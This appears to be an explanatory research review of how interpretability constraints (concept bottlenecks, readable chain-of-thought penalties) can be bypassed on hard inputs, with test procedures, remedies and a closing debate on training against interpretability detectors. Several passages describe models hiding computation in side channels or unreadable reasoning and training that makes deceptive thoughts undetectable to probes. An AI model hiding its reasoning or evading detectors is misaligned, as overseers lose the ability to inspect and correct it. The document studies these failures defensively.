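| Task, judged honesty and information | 3.95 | 3.33 | 4.00 | 2.47 |

Legibility was almost perfect in every case, even where the text revealed least, so a team that checked only whether the reasoning was easy to follow would have missed the difference. Coverage is a better guide, but it can also be misleading. On the mathematics problems, coverage rose when the researchers added the honesty reward, even though mutual information fell further.

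It is unclear how much the information reward lowers accuracy. In a separate test on graduate-level science questions, a larger model scored 81.6% with the reward and 91.4% when trained for the task alone. But two other runs with the reward, using different prompts, scored 91.3% and 90.0%. In the 91.3% run, the model was told in its prompt that the evaluator favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable. It then copied the answer into its reasoning at least twice in 55% of chains, up from 4%. Copying did little to raise the measured information, but it illustrates how reasoning can make an answer predictable without explaining it.

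The experiments don't compare easy and hard inputs. The mathematics set contained only hard problems, which another model solved less than 10% of the time.

### Necessary text and legible text

A model could solve the cup problem by giving each of the 60 arrangements a private label and writing one label after each instruction. The model would need this chain to find the answer, but a person who didn't know the labels couldn't follow it. He and colleagues state that their theorems don't require the chain to be readable. William Merrill, whose earlier theoretical work they build on, told Quanta Magazine, "There's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense."

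The two predictions can therefore both be right, because one concerns where the computation happens and the other how the model writes it down. A fixed number of layers pushes long serial reasoning into the text, but whether people can read that text depends on training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect current chains to be fairly readable because models first learn to write by imitating people, and reinforcement learning has so far changed how they write less than it might. They warn that much more reinforcement learning could weaken the influence of that early imitation.

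On a long serial problem, a model without internal loops will get more answers wrong if it avoids a penalty on unreadable text by reasoning silently. To keep its accuracy, it has to write out its reasoning in either plain wording or some other wording, so g(x) is the gain from using the other wording. If plain language works almost as well, even a modest penalty should keep the reasoning readable on hard problems. DeepSeek's language reward lowered performance only slightly, which suggests that this gain is small, although the result is an average and concerns only the choice of language. The gain could be much larger when the model reasons badly in the required language, as the Swahili results suggest.

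## How can one test whether a constraint fails on hard inputs?

Most of the results so far are averages over all inputs, and an average can't distinguish a constraint that mostly works everywhere from one that fails only on hard inputs. Five steps can test for a bypass, for its growth with difficulty and for its cause:

1. Rate how hard each test input is without using the model under test, and sort the inputs into groups.
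2. Measure readability in each group, including on its least readable inputs.
3. Cut the bypass and measure how much accuracy each group loses.
4. Edit the readable variables and check whether the answers change as the explanation predicts.
5. Repeat all of this on models trained at several values of λ, including zero.

### Rating difficulty without the tested model

Problem size is the cleanest measure of difficulty, because adding characters to a knights-and-knaves puzzle, or instructions to the cup problem, makes it harder without changing its topic. The time an expert needs to read an X-ray or answer an exam question is a reasonable substitute.

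But what takes people a long time isn't always hard for a language model. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, rated the questions in six benchmarks from the published results of more than 4,000 language models per benchmark. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability θ and each question's difficulty β together:

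probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model with ability θ = 1 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question with difficulty β = −1 and a 12% chance with β = 3. Models that had played no part in the ratings also did worse as the questions got harder, when these were sorted by rated difficulty into ten equal groups. Most human measures of difficulty agreed poorly with the ratings. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with rated difficulty on the school word problems in GSM8K, but −0.08 on the competition problems in MATH. It is therefore safer to use two difficulty ratings and check that the result holds for both.

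Few tasks have thousands of published results, but a handful of reference models may be enough to measure difficulty. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) averages a difficulty score over four models of about 7 billion parameters to study how stronger models do on questions that are hard for weaker ones. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that photographs one image network got wrong in all eight training runs were also hard for a network with a different design.

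The tested model's own loss is a poor measure of an input's difficulty, mainly because a bypass lowers it. Suppose the loss on an input is 1.6 nats with the readable route alone and 0.1 with the bypass. The input would be rated easy, so the hard group would omit the inputs the test is meant to find. The rating would also change with λ, so the last step would compare different inputs at each value of λ.

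A high loss can also mean that the label is wrong. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in controlled experiments, the examples with the highest loss were overwhelmingly mislabelled. An earlier version of the paper (2021) reports this on three image datasets with only 10% label noise. Discarding every high-loss input wouldn't solve the problem, because it would also remove hard inputs, as *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) points out.

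Mindermann and colleagues addressed this by subtracting the loss of a small reference model trained on separate data. That model can't predict wrong labels either, so the subtraction cancels most of their loss. A difficulty rating could instead subtract a large reference model's loss from a small one's. On a hard input with the right label, the small model might give the answer a probability of 10% and the large one 90%, a difference of 2.2 nats. On a mislabelled input, both models give the wrong label a low probability, so the difference is near zero or negative. Someone should check the inputs that both models get wrong, since these may be mislabelled or extremely hard.

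### Readability in each group

One measure of readability is the concept share, the fraction of the evidence for an answer that comes from named concepts. Suppose a model's concept share is 0.92 on the easiest 90% of inputs and 0.40 on the other 10%. Its average is 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.868. A model with a share of 0.87 on every input has almost the same average, but a reader can rely on its explanations far more on hard inputs.

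The lowest percentiles would distinguish these two models even without a difficulty rating. At the 5th percentile, the concept share is 0.40 in the first model and 0.87 in the second. Percentiles can also show how the share varies within the hard group, where a mean of 0.40 might come from a share of 0.40 on every input or from 0.80 on half of them and zero on the rest.

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) compared three published circuits with their full models and found that each circuit's worst results were far worse than its average. For each task, it paired each of 1,000 ordinary inputs with each of 1,000 altered ones, making a million pairs. The altered inputs supplied the values for everything outside the circuit.

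A low percentile doesn't show that the unreadable inputs are hard. Single inputs are also weak evidence. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that agreement between a circuit and its model on one input is very little evidence that they compute the answer in the same way, because a poor circuit can match the model by coincidence. Extreme cases are useful for choosing what to inspect, but conclusions should be based on groups of inputs.

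Equal readability in all groups is evidence against selective washing out, at least for failures that the measure can detect. For example, a concept score computed only from yes-or-no values would miss leakage in the decimals. If readability is lower on hard inputs, the next step is to test whether the model's answers depend on the unreadable part.

### Cutting the bypass

A researcher can cut a bypass by replacing what it carries with a value that doesn't depend on the input, such as the average over the training data. Debot and Marra do this to concept models with a side channel and measure how often the prediction stays the same. They compute this score over the whole dataset, but a researcher can also compute it, along with the loss of accuracy, for each difficulty group.

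Suppose a model is right on 98% of easy inputs and 80% of hard ones, and cutting the bypass lowers these figures to 97% and 30%. If 90% of inputs are easy, overall accuracy falls only from 96.2% to 90.3%, which understates how much the model depends on the bypass for hard inputs. If accuracy had instead fallen by about six percentage points in both groups, the result would count against selective washing out.

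The hard group has to be large enough to measure precisely. By Hoeffding's inequality, which Debot and Marra use to bound the error of their score, 1,000 random inputs give a 95% margin of error of at most 4.3 percentage points. If only 100 of them are hard, the margin for the hard group is 13.6 points. A better plan is to collect about 1,000 hard inputs deliberately and correct for their overrepresentation when calculating the overall average.

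Cutting the bypass can exaggerate how much the model depends on it. If the bypass was always on during training, the part of the model that produces the answer never learned to work without it, and may give bad answers even when the readable part contains enough information. One check is to retrain only the answer-producing part with the bypass cut and the rest of the model frozen. If cutting the bypass lowers accuracy on the hard inputs from 80% to 30%, and retraining raises it to 65%, the readable part contains enough information to recover 35 of the 50 lost points.

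Retraining measures whether the model needs the bypass, while the original cut measures whether the model uses it. A model can use a side channel it doesn't need, and for the purposes of explanation that still counts as a bypass. Debot and Marra tested models on adding two handwritten digits and found that models trained only for accuracy relied on their side channels, even though knowing the digits is enough to get the sum.

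Another check uses dropout, which switches the bypass off at random during training so that the model learns to work without it and is prepared for a later cut. However, dropout also discourages the model from using the bypass, so the result describes a somewhat different model from one trained without dropout. In Debot and Marra's comparison on photographs of celebrities, dropout reduced reliance on the side channel only as far as it could without lowering accuracy.

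A cut can also understate dependence. Some language models have backup components that take over when a researcher disables the usual ones, and a cut does not remove information that has leaked into the concept values. The cut may also be incomplete. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that most circuit studies keep every outgoing connection of the chosen components, including those outside the circuit, which can make the circuit look better than it is.

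### A cutting test on right and wrong answers

The published experiment closest to this step is in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), which replaced everything outside a circuit with fixed or borrowed values and checked whether the circuit still gave the same answer as the full model. The paper ran this check separately for prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong.

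In one task, the language model GPT-2 small reads a sentence with two names, one of which appears again as the person giving something away, and has to name the recipient. The model made 884 mistakes in 100,000 prompts. When values outside the circuit were replaced with their averages, four kinds of circuit matched the model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. One of these circuits, which researchers had worked out by hand, reproduced 15.2% of the mistakes, yet agreed with the model on almost 99% of all prompts.

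The mistakes that circuit failed to reproduce came from computation outside it. When Zhang and colleagues restored 63 selected pairs of an attention head and a position in the sentence, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the mistakes in a new sample, up from 14.2%. Its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Restoring randomly chosen pairs reproduced at most 41.3% of the mistakes. Some of the restored computation used information about the object in the sentence, such as a bone. Replacing that information with information about a snack corrected 107 of the 137 newly reproduced mistakes, although the object is irrelevant to who receives it.

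This is strong evidence that a readable account can match a model on average and miss most of what happens in a small group of prompts. It is weaker evidence about difficulty, because the prompts were grouped by whether the model answered them correctly. A hard prompt that the model solved through a bypass would be in the correct group.

The result also depends on how close the decisions were. When a model's top two answers score almost equally, any small disturbance can change which one it gives, and mistakes are often close decisions of this kind. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared right and wrong answers with the same margin between the top two candidates. On one set of science questions, a circuit for a Llama model gave the same answer as the full model on 80.0% of all correct answers but on only 46.7% of the matched ones, lower than the 54.9% for mistakes. In the recipient task,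 the gap in agreement between right and wrong answers remained for every circuit after matching.

The results also depended on the replacement values. With values from other prompts instead of averages, the handmade circuit reproduced 40.6% of the mistakes, but its agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2%. A researcher should try at least two kinds of replacement and report both groups' results, since the gap between them can also shrink because the circuit got worse on the easy group. The study provides no evidence about λ, because the models were trained without an interpretability term and the researchers looked for the circuits afterward.

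### Editing the readable variables

Cutting the bypass shows what the model loses without it. A researcher can also leave the bypass in place and edit the readable part to see whether that part controls the answer. In the knee example, if the explanation implies that a narrowed joint space raises the grade by one, changing that finding to "normal" should lower the grade by one. The researcher makes the same kinds of edit in every difficulty group and counts how often the answer changes as predicted. If the edits work equally well on easy and hard inputs, that is evidence against selective washing out.

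*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) replaces a model's predicted concept values with correct ones and, separately, with deliberately wrong ones. If the model bypasses its concepts, its output should change little in either case. The wrong values are especially useful for comparing levels of difficulty, because the predicted concepts are usually already correct on easy inputs, which leaves little to correct. The paper treats the results as a measure of responsiveness and warns against reading them as a direct measure of leakage.

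Parisini and colleagues exposed a leaky model by replacing its concept values with the true ones. They conclude that a poor response to such edits always indicates leakage in an ordinary concept bottleneck model, but that a good response doesn't rule it out. Among models that represent each concept by a long list of numbers, those with more leakage can even respond better.

A weak response to an edit can also have causes other than a failed constraint. In one type of model described in *Measuring What Matters*, an edit switches a concept between two learned vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent". If the model never learned to recognise the concept, the two vectors are nearly identical, so the edit does almost nothing. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), edits generally worked best when the final predictor had trained on human labels.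 On a set of skin images, correcting the concepts made models with sequential or joint training less accurate. The paper suggests that the limited list of concepts may be partly responsible.

Edits are harder to interpret in a model with a separate bypass, or residual. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that editing a concept often leaves the residual unchanged, so the residual can still supply evidence for the old value. Their model learns how concepts and residual vary together, and adjusts the residual whenever someone edits a concept. This should make corrections more useful, but it makes the test less clear, because the edit may change the answer through the residual. A researcher testing such a model should repeat the edits with the residual held fixed.

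Hard inputs can also look more responsive than they are, because an answer that wins by a small margin flips easily. Measuring the change in the answer's score as well as whether the answer flips helps, or matching the groups by margin as Zhang and colleagues did.

### Sweeping the penalty weight from zero

The first four steps can show that a model uses a bypass more on hard inputs, but not that the interpretability term contributed to this, because a model trained without the term might have the same gap. The invented examples below all have the same final concept shares, 0.92 on easy inputs and 0.40 on hard ones, but different baselines.

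| Easy and hard at λ = 0 | Easy and hard at λ = 0.1 | Effect of the interpretability term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.92 and 0.40 | Made only the easy inputs readable |
| 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.92 and 0.40 | Pushed hard computation out of the readable part |
| 0.75 and 0.23 | 0.92 and 0.40 | Helped both groups equally, so the gap was already there |
| 0.92 and 0.40 | 0.92 and 0.40 | None |

Only the first two rows support the claim that the term caused the split, and the second would be more worrying. In a concept model, nothing ties the concept units to their names when λ = 0, so the baseline needs another measure, such as concept predictors fitted to the trained model.

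The sweep also tests the threshold rule's prediction that easy inputs become readable at a lower λ than hard ones. If both groups become readable at the same λ, or the hard inputs do so first, the rule is wrong for that model. The sweep has to continue until the hard inputs become readable or the model stops learning the task.

Each value of λ also needs several training runs. In a test of the tree penalty by Wu and colleagues, seven of ten runs with a strong penalty produced trees with the same structure, but the trees varied a lot under a weak penalty. A single run at λ = 0 would therefore be an unreliable baseline.

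Wu and colleagues came close to testing this in their work on regional trees. They trained models at 14 penalty weights from 0.0001 to 10, with three runs each, and compared them with unpenalised networks. On an artificial task with five regions, the average path length was 17.9 questions without a penalty, 6.3 with the single-tree penalty, and 8.1 when the penalty applied only to the most complex region. All three figures are averages over the five regions, so they don't show whether one region kept its long paths. Measuring each region separately would have given much better evidence about the cause.

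Debot and Marra also varied the weight of a penalty on the side channel and included models without the penalty. On the celebrity photographs, a model with the penalty relied much less on its side channel and was almost as accurate as one without (84.75% against 84.94%). Such a small drop in average accuracy could occur whether the penalty worked on every photograph or left the side channel in use on the few difficult ones.

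### Other reasons why hard inputs look unreadable

Rare topics are often hard, and a model may explain them badly because it has seen few examples. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* shows that difficulty can also depend on the rest of the data, since photographs that were hard to learn alongside others were not hard to learn alone. A network trained on a single photograph took about 41 steps to learn it if it came from the hardest group and about 43 if it came from the easiest. To separate rarity from difficulty, a researcher can compare common hard inputs with rare easy ones, or keep to a single topic and vary only the problem size. If readability depends on rarity and not difficulty, the result counts against selective washing out.

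Missing concepts are a more serious problem, because they can produce the whole pattern without any unusual behaviour by the model. One can check for them by training a predictor on the true concept labels and measuring its accuracy in each group. If it gets 98% of easy inputs right and only 50% of hard ones, no model could answer the hard inputs well from the concepts alone. The interpretability term still fails on those inputs, but a longer list of concepts would probably help more than a higher λ. *Measuring What Matters* uses artificial images of robots with one concept deliberately left out, so researchers can trace each failure to its cause.

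Longer answers can score as less readable even when their individual lines are equally readable. If each line of reasoning has a 1% chance of containing something unreadable, a ten-line answer has about a 10% chance of at least one lapse, and a 200-line answer about 87%. Counting lapses per line or per word avoids this. Human or AI judges may also get worse at following long texts. A useful control is a long but easy input, such as 20 simple problems in a row. If the reasoning on it scores as low as the reasoning on hard problems, the score is probably at fault.

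### How much of the test exists

Several published studies cover parts of the procedure, but none appears to combine all five steps.

| Study | Independent difficulty rating | Results by group | Bypass cut | Readable part edited | Sweep from λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | No, the model's own errors | Yes | Yes | In a case study | No |
| Debot and Marra | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
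| Wu and colleagues | No | Averages over regions | No | No | Yes |
| Ragkousis and Parbhoo | No, groups by missing concepts | Yes | Yes, for leaked information | No | Averages only |
| Wang and colleagues, on language mixing | Yes, number of characters | Yes | No | No | No |

Running the whole test on Debot and Marra's digit task would take little compute. The digits always determine the sum, so missing concepts could not explain a gap, and longer lists of digits would make the problem harder without changing the topic. The penalty on the side channel already has an adjustable weight that can start at zero. Each model would have to train on short and long lists together, because the threshold rule applies to easy and hard inputs that share one λ.

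## What keeps a constraint in force on hard inputs, and at what cost?

A model bypasses its readable part on an input x when g(x) > λr(x), meaning the bypass reduces the task loss by more than the interpretability term adds to the total loss. Engineers can try to remove the bypass, keep the task loss from affecting the readable part, raise λ on the inputs that need it, or improve the readable part until a bypass reduces the task loss only slightly. If these fail, they can at least tell users which answers came through the bypass.

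### Yes-or-no concepts

A model can easily pass extra information through the decimals in a concept's value, so one remedy is to remove them. A final predictor that receives only "hooked beak: yes" can't distinguish 0.83 from 0.91. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts contained no information about the answer. A model that passed on probabilities was highly accurate, which only leakage can explain. With yes-or-no values, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing.

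Rounding also discards real uncertainty about a concept. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) keep this uncertainty in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* by drawing 200 sets of yes-or-no concepts for each input and averaging the final predictor's answers. A concept with a probability of 60% is then "yes" in about 120 of the sets. The final predictor trains only on true labels, so it can't learn a code.

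They blame part of the usual loss of accuracy on predicting each concept separately. An animal can't have both fur and scales, but separate predictions sometimes give it both. Their improved model predicts the concepts one after another, basing each prediction partly on the earlier ones. They tested it on the bird photographs and on hospital records, where it predicted a score that warns of a patient's decline. The concept columns show how often a model got every concept right at once, which is a much stricter standard than average concept accuracy.

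| Model | Birds: all concepts right | Birds: species right | Patients: all concepts right | Patients: score right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% | 32.1% | 47.9% |
| Yes-or-no | 68.0% | 79.5% | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| Yes-or-no, one after another | 81.4% | 81.7% | 41.0% | 48.5% |

The improved model was about as accurate as the leaky one, but it took about five times as long to train on the bird data and seven times as long on the hospital records, judging by the approximate times that Havasi and colleagues report.

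In both tasks, the full list of concepts determines the answer. When the researchers removed concepts, the yes-or-no model became less accurate, and they recovered the lost accuracy by adding a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no values. This channel lets the model bypass the named concepts again, but users can turn it off. A small extra network estimates the unnamed values from the named ones, so the model can also answer from the named concepts alone.

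Yes-or-no concept values can still leak information if there are enough of them. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) points out that irrelevant concepts can pass on unintended information, as the 100 meaningless concepts did in the experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues. To prevent this, *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* restricts which concepts each answer can depend on. In its clothing task, "T-shirt", "pullover" and "shirt" each depend only on the concept "tops". The true labels of the task's eight concepts allow at most 60% accuracy. Accuracy was 90.3% without the restrictions and 57.3% with them. The paper counts only accuracy above the 60% ceiling as leakage, so a model below the ceiling could still leak a little.

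### A limit on the information in each concept

The usual concept loss requires a concept's internal value to encode that concept but doesn't stop it from encoding other information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) adds a penalty when the value differs from what the concept's label alone would predict. For the concept "hooked beak", the value should be near 3 for every bird that has one and near −3 for every other bird. During training, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 blurs small differences between values. Moving a hooked-beaked bird's value from 3 to 3.5 increases the penalty by 0.125 nats, multiplied by a weight γ, whereas the same move would slightly lower the usual concept loss.

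This penalizes leakage more heavily, but it is still a soft constraint. The researchers tested it on naming an object's shape in two sets of artificial images, MPI3D and Shapes3D. They omitted some helpful properties, such as the object's horizontal position, from the concept list. Leakage is the share of the uncertainty about these omitted properties that the model's internal values remove, beyond what the named concepts reveal.

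| Model | MPI3D: leakage | MPI3D: answers right | Shapes3D: leakage | Shapes3D: answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept model | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.1% | 100% |
| Low γ | 10.7% | 92.7% | 2.5% | 100% |
| Medium γ | 6.7% | 46.0% | 0.2% | 32.2% |
| High γ | 0.0% | 24.9% | 0.0% | 30.1% |

Leakage can have a large effect on accuracy even when the leakage score is small. On Shapes3D, the low γ removed most of the leakage without lowering accuracy. With no leakage, the model got only 30% of answers right, so the last 2.5% was enough to supply the other 70 percentage points.

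The researchers also left out properties that don't help with the task, such as vertical position, and even the low γ removed all information about them. The threshold rule predicts this, because useless information has a g of zero, so any penalty outweighs it, while useful information remains until the penalty is strong. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although it compares kinds of information rather than easy and hard inputs.

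The method reduced leakage much less on ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the high γ lowered it only from 18.5% to 17.6%, while accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.5%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all the extra information is still difficult on highly varied data.

### Switching off the second path at random

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* uses dropout as a remedy, switching off the whole side channel with probability p during training. It measures what share of the model's predictive power comes from the concepts and recommends keeping that share above one half. Setting p = 0.8 usually worked well. On the bird photographs, the share stayed above one half at p = 0.8 even with only about a tenth of the concepts. At p = 0.1, it fell below one half once about 40% of the concepts were removed.

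However, random removal doesn't penalise the model for using the bypass. Suppose the final predictor learns to work well both with and without it. On a hard input with g = 1.5 nats and p = 0.8, the bypass is available 20% of the time, so using it lowers the average loss by 0.3 nats and adds no penalty. At any p below 1, using the bypass whenever it is available still lowers the loss. Random removal can discourage the bypass only if the final predictor is too simple to handle both situations well.

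The clothing experiment fits this account. Even with p close to 1, the model with eight concepts stayed as accurate as an ordinary network, at about 92%. Its side channel varied a lot for T-shirts, shirts and ankle boots, which the concepts don't distinguish from similar items, but hardly at all for trousers and dresses, which the concepts are enough to identify. If "hard" means that the concepts are insufficient, this is close to selective washing out, which an average share above one half would not reveal.

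Debot and Marra instead penalise the difference between the model's answers with and without the side channel. On the celebrity photographs, this penalty reduced reliance on the side channel more than random removal did. But it has the same weight on every input, so the threshold rule applies to it too.

### Keeping the task loss out of the readable part

Training in separate stages prevents the task loss from changing the concepts, but the odd-or-even experiment showed that a final predictor can still find extra information in the concept values. Independent training, in which the final predictor learns from human labels, prevents this too. Makonnen and colleagues explain that it lowers accuracy because the concept predictor and the final predictor can't communicate during training. In the bird experiment by Havasi and colleagues, a model that passed on probabilities identified the species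 correctly 72.8% of the time with independent training and 82.7% with the best joint training.

Engineers can also train all the parts together and block selected gradients, so that one loss can't change certain parameters. Debot and Marra tried one such method, called detach, and it only slightly reduced reliance on the side channel. This is expected, because blocking gradients protects the concepts' meaning but doesn't make the final predictor use them.

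Deleting just one direction from the gradient is even less effective. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, gives the example of training a model on mathematics written in pirate speech. If engineers remove the part of each gradient that corresponds to pirate speech, the model eventually learns to represent pirate speech in another way.

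Gradient routing controls which parameters each training signal can change. It could in principle reserve some parameters for readable computation and protect them from the task loss. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's post *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) suggests gradient routing for a related purpose, but asks whether suitable parameters exist and whether training would find a more roundabout way to defeat the interpretability tool. Routing also has the same limitation as detach, because the model can still use unprotected parameters on hard inputs.

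### A separate penalty weight for each input

A single λ is too low for some inputs because it is the same for all of them. Instead, each training input i can have its own multiplier λᵢ and its own limit. After each round of training, the multiplier changes according to this rule, where rᵢ is the input's interpretability term:

λᵢ ← λᵢ + step size × (rᵢ − limit), but never below zero

In the earlier example, hard inputs had g = 1.5 and the penalty weight was 0.1. Suppose every multiplier starts at 0.1, the step size is 0.25 and the limit is zero, so no input may use the bypass. Easy inputs already comply, so their multipliers stay at 0.1. A hard input uses the bypass, so rᵢ = 1 and its multiplier rises by 0.25 per round, reaching 1.6 after six rounds. The penalty is then larger than the 1.5 nats that the bypass saves, so the model stops using the bypass on that input. The loss on each hard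 input rises by 1.5 nats, which adds 0.15 nats to the average loss over all inputs.

A single λ of 1.6 would have given the same result here. But with separate multipliers, nobody has to know the right value in advance, and a good average can't compensate for a hard input that breaks its limit.

*Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies this method to fine-tuning language models, with one multiplier per training example. A new input has no multiplier, so the model has to generalise from the examples that did. The paper reports that the distribution of violations carried over to new data. *Feasible Learning* (2025) limits the prediction loss on each example and reports fewer extreme losses than ordinary training, with similar compute. Its multipliers also correlated with how hard each example was to fit, so an engineer could use them to find the inputs where a constraint is hardest to satisfy.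 This supports the mechanism but doesn't show that it would keep a model readable, because the limit was on prediction loss rather than on unreadable computation.

The theory offers only limited reassurance. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021), part of a line of research associated with Chamon and Ribeiro, uses a stricter definition of learning that covers both accuracy and whether a model meets its requirements, because ordinary guarantees cover only accuracy. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) adds that when the loss is not convex, even the best multipliers may only determine an average over several nearly optimal models. In the example, using and not using the bypass have the same total loss when λᵢ is exactly 1.5. If the constraint limits bypass use to one half, an even mixture of the two models meets it, but training might produce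 the model that always uses the bypass.

### When an input can't comply

A model can always meet a limit on bypass use if wrong answers are acceptable. But suppose the task loss on every input must also stay below 0.5 nats. On one hard input, the loss is 1.6 with the readable route alone and 0.1 with the bypass, so no choice satisfies both limits. The readability multiplier rises when the model uses the bypass, and the accuracy multiplier rises when it stops. Both keep growing, which gives this input more and more influence on the parameters that all inputs share. A mislabelled example could have the same effect.

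*Everywhere Learning* (2026) considers capping the multipliers, which is equivalent to letting each example exceed its limit at a fixed penalty rate. In a curve-fitting example with a cap of 1.3, the model broke the limit on a small fraction of the training points, which gave a smoother curve that generalised better. In the example here, a cap of 1.3 would be below the 1.5 nats that the bypass saves, so every hard input would use the bypass again. This cap would therefore bring back selective washing out, but engineers could at least see which training inputs had reached it.

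### A penalty on the worst group

Another way to avoid averaging is to penalise only the least readable group, as Wu and colleagues did with their regional trees. Suppose the easy and hard inputs form two groups, and the penalty is λ times the average bypass use in whichever group uses it more. Once the model uses the bypass on all hard inputs, using it on easy ones adds nothing to the penalty, so the model uses it everywhere or nowhere. Using it everywhere saves 0.168 nats on average, so any λ above 0.168 makes every input readable. With the ordinary average, λ had to exceed 1.5 to do this.

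Accuracy falls by the same amount in both cases. The main advantage is that if λ is too low, every input becomes unreadable, so a spot check on easy cases will reveal the problem. But someone has to define the groups before training, and the average within a group can still hide exceptions.

### Making the bypass less useful

A model gains little from a bypass if the readable route already gives good answers. In the clothing task, adding three concepts about the season raised the highest accuracy possible from the true concept labels from 60% to 100%. A model with no side channel improved from 57.1% to 92.3%, close to an ordinary network's 92.7%. Adding a side channel then raised accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The extra concepts gave a much better trade-off than any of the penalties above, but missing concepts are rarely so easy to identify.

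Havasi and colleagues propose a completeness score to check for missing concepts. It is the information the concepts give about the answer, divided by the information the concepts and the input give together. A score of 1 means the input adds nothing. The score is an average, so a team concerned about hard inputs should compute it separately for them. New concepts also need labels. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* describes earlier work in which language models propose the concepts and image-text models label them. This saves human effort, but someone should still check the labels.

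Even when the concepts are sufficient, the final predictor may be too simple to use them. In Debot and Marra's digit-addition task, models with a linear final predictor could be accurate or independent of their side channel, but not both. Models with a neural final predictor could be both, but a reader can't follow that last step. One rule-based model also failed at first. After Debot and Marra changed how it learned its rules, it was almost perfectly accurate without relying on the side channel, and its rules were still readable.

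With a better readable route, a small penalty is enough to keep the constraint in force. Some penalty is still needed, because models trained only for accuracy used their side channels even when they didn't need them. If a bypass reduces the loss by only 0.02 nats even on hard inputs, a λ of 0.1 prevents its use on all of them.

### Telling users when the bypass decided

Sometimes the answer depends on things nobody can name, and removing the side channel would reduce accuracy too much. Debot and Marra's comparison of predictions with and without the side channel can still identify answers that the concepts don't support, and it also works for a single patient. If the two predictions agree, the doctor sees the answer and the findings. If they differ, the system can warn the doctor, refuse to answer or refer the case to a specialist.

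The invented model in the previous section was right on 98% of easy inputs and 80% of hard ones, or 97% and 30% with its bypass cut. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of them hard cases, the predictions with and without the bypass would differ for at least 59 patients, including at least 50 of the hard cases. That may be a reasonable number to refer to a specialist. But the findings help a specialist least in these cases, and the model would often have been wrong on them without the bypass.

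Agreement between the two predictions shows only that the concept values are enough to produce the answer. Those values may contain leaked information, so the comparison is more reliable with yes-or-no concepts, whose values can hold less of it.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes, as future work, making the model's use of its side channel depend on how uncertain the concept predictions are. This would deliberately build selective washing out into the model. That seems acceptable if users can see when the side channel is on, since most of the danger comes from an explanation that looks the same whether it is on or off.

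### The dispute over training on interpretability signals

Some AI safety researchers object to using interpretability tools in training. Byrnes quotes a 2022 warning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." As with the earlier deception probe, training may make the thought undetectable instead of removing it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, calls this kind of training "the most forbidden technique". He thinks developers should train only on a model's outputs, because they need interpretability tools to detect misbehavior.

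Byrnes agrees that the straightforward version is almost certainly a bad idea for language models, but he defends a narrow exception. His example is compassion. People can feel bad because they believe a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must respond to the content of a belief. He argues that this works because people learn beliefs and desires separately. The reward changes what a person wants but doesn't directly change the beliefs that triggered it, so it can't directly train the person to hide them. He later added that the reward can still make the system choose a plan to deceive more often if that plan already exists and doesn't trigger the detector.

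Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends research on the method without claiming that developers should use it in their most advanced models. He argues that all training optimises an imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that whether internal measures are especially fragile is an empirical question. He expects an intervention to keep working if the model has another good way to do the task. He is more worried about methods that keep retraining the detector, because they may train a model to be hard to read with any similar tool. If the detector stays fixed, researchers may be able to train a new one afterwards.

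Goodfire trained a language model to make fewer false statements, using a detector as a source of reward. It ran the detector on a frozen copy of the model, which training could not change. The company reports that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the detector still worked on the trained model. It also proposes using interpretability tools that need little compute during training and different, more thorough ones for testing. Critics reply that training pressure will move to the parts of the model that nobody understands. Goodfire's results are encouraging, but they are the company's own, and a detector that still finds false statements may not find deception.

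### Which arguments apply to washing out

Yudkowsky's warning is about a measure that stops working. When a constraint is outweighed, the measure may still work, as in the X-ray example, so anyone who checks the penalty on hard inputs can see the failure. When a model evades a detector, the penalty is low, so checking it doesn't reveal the failure.

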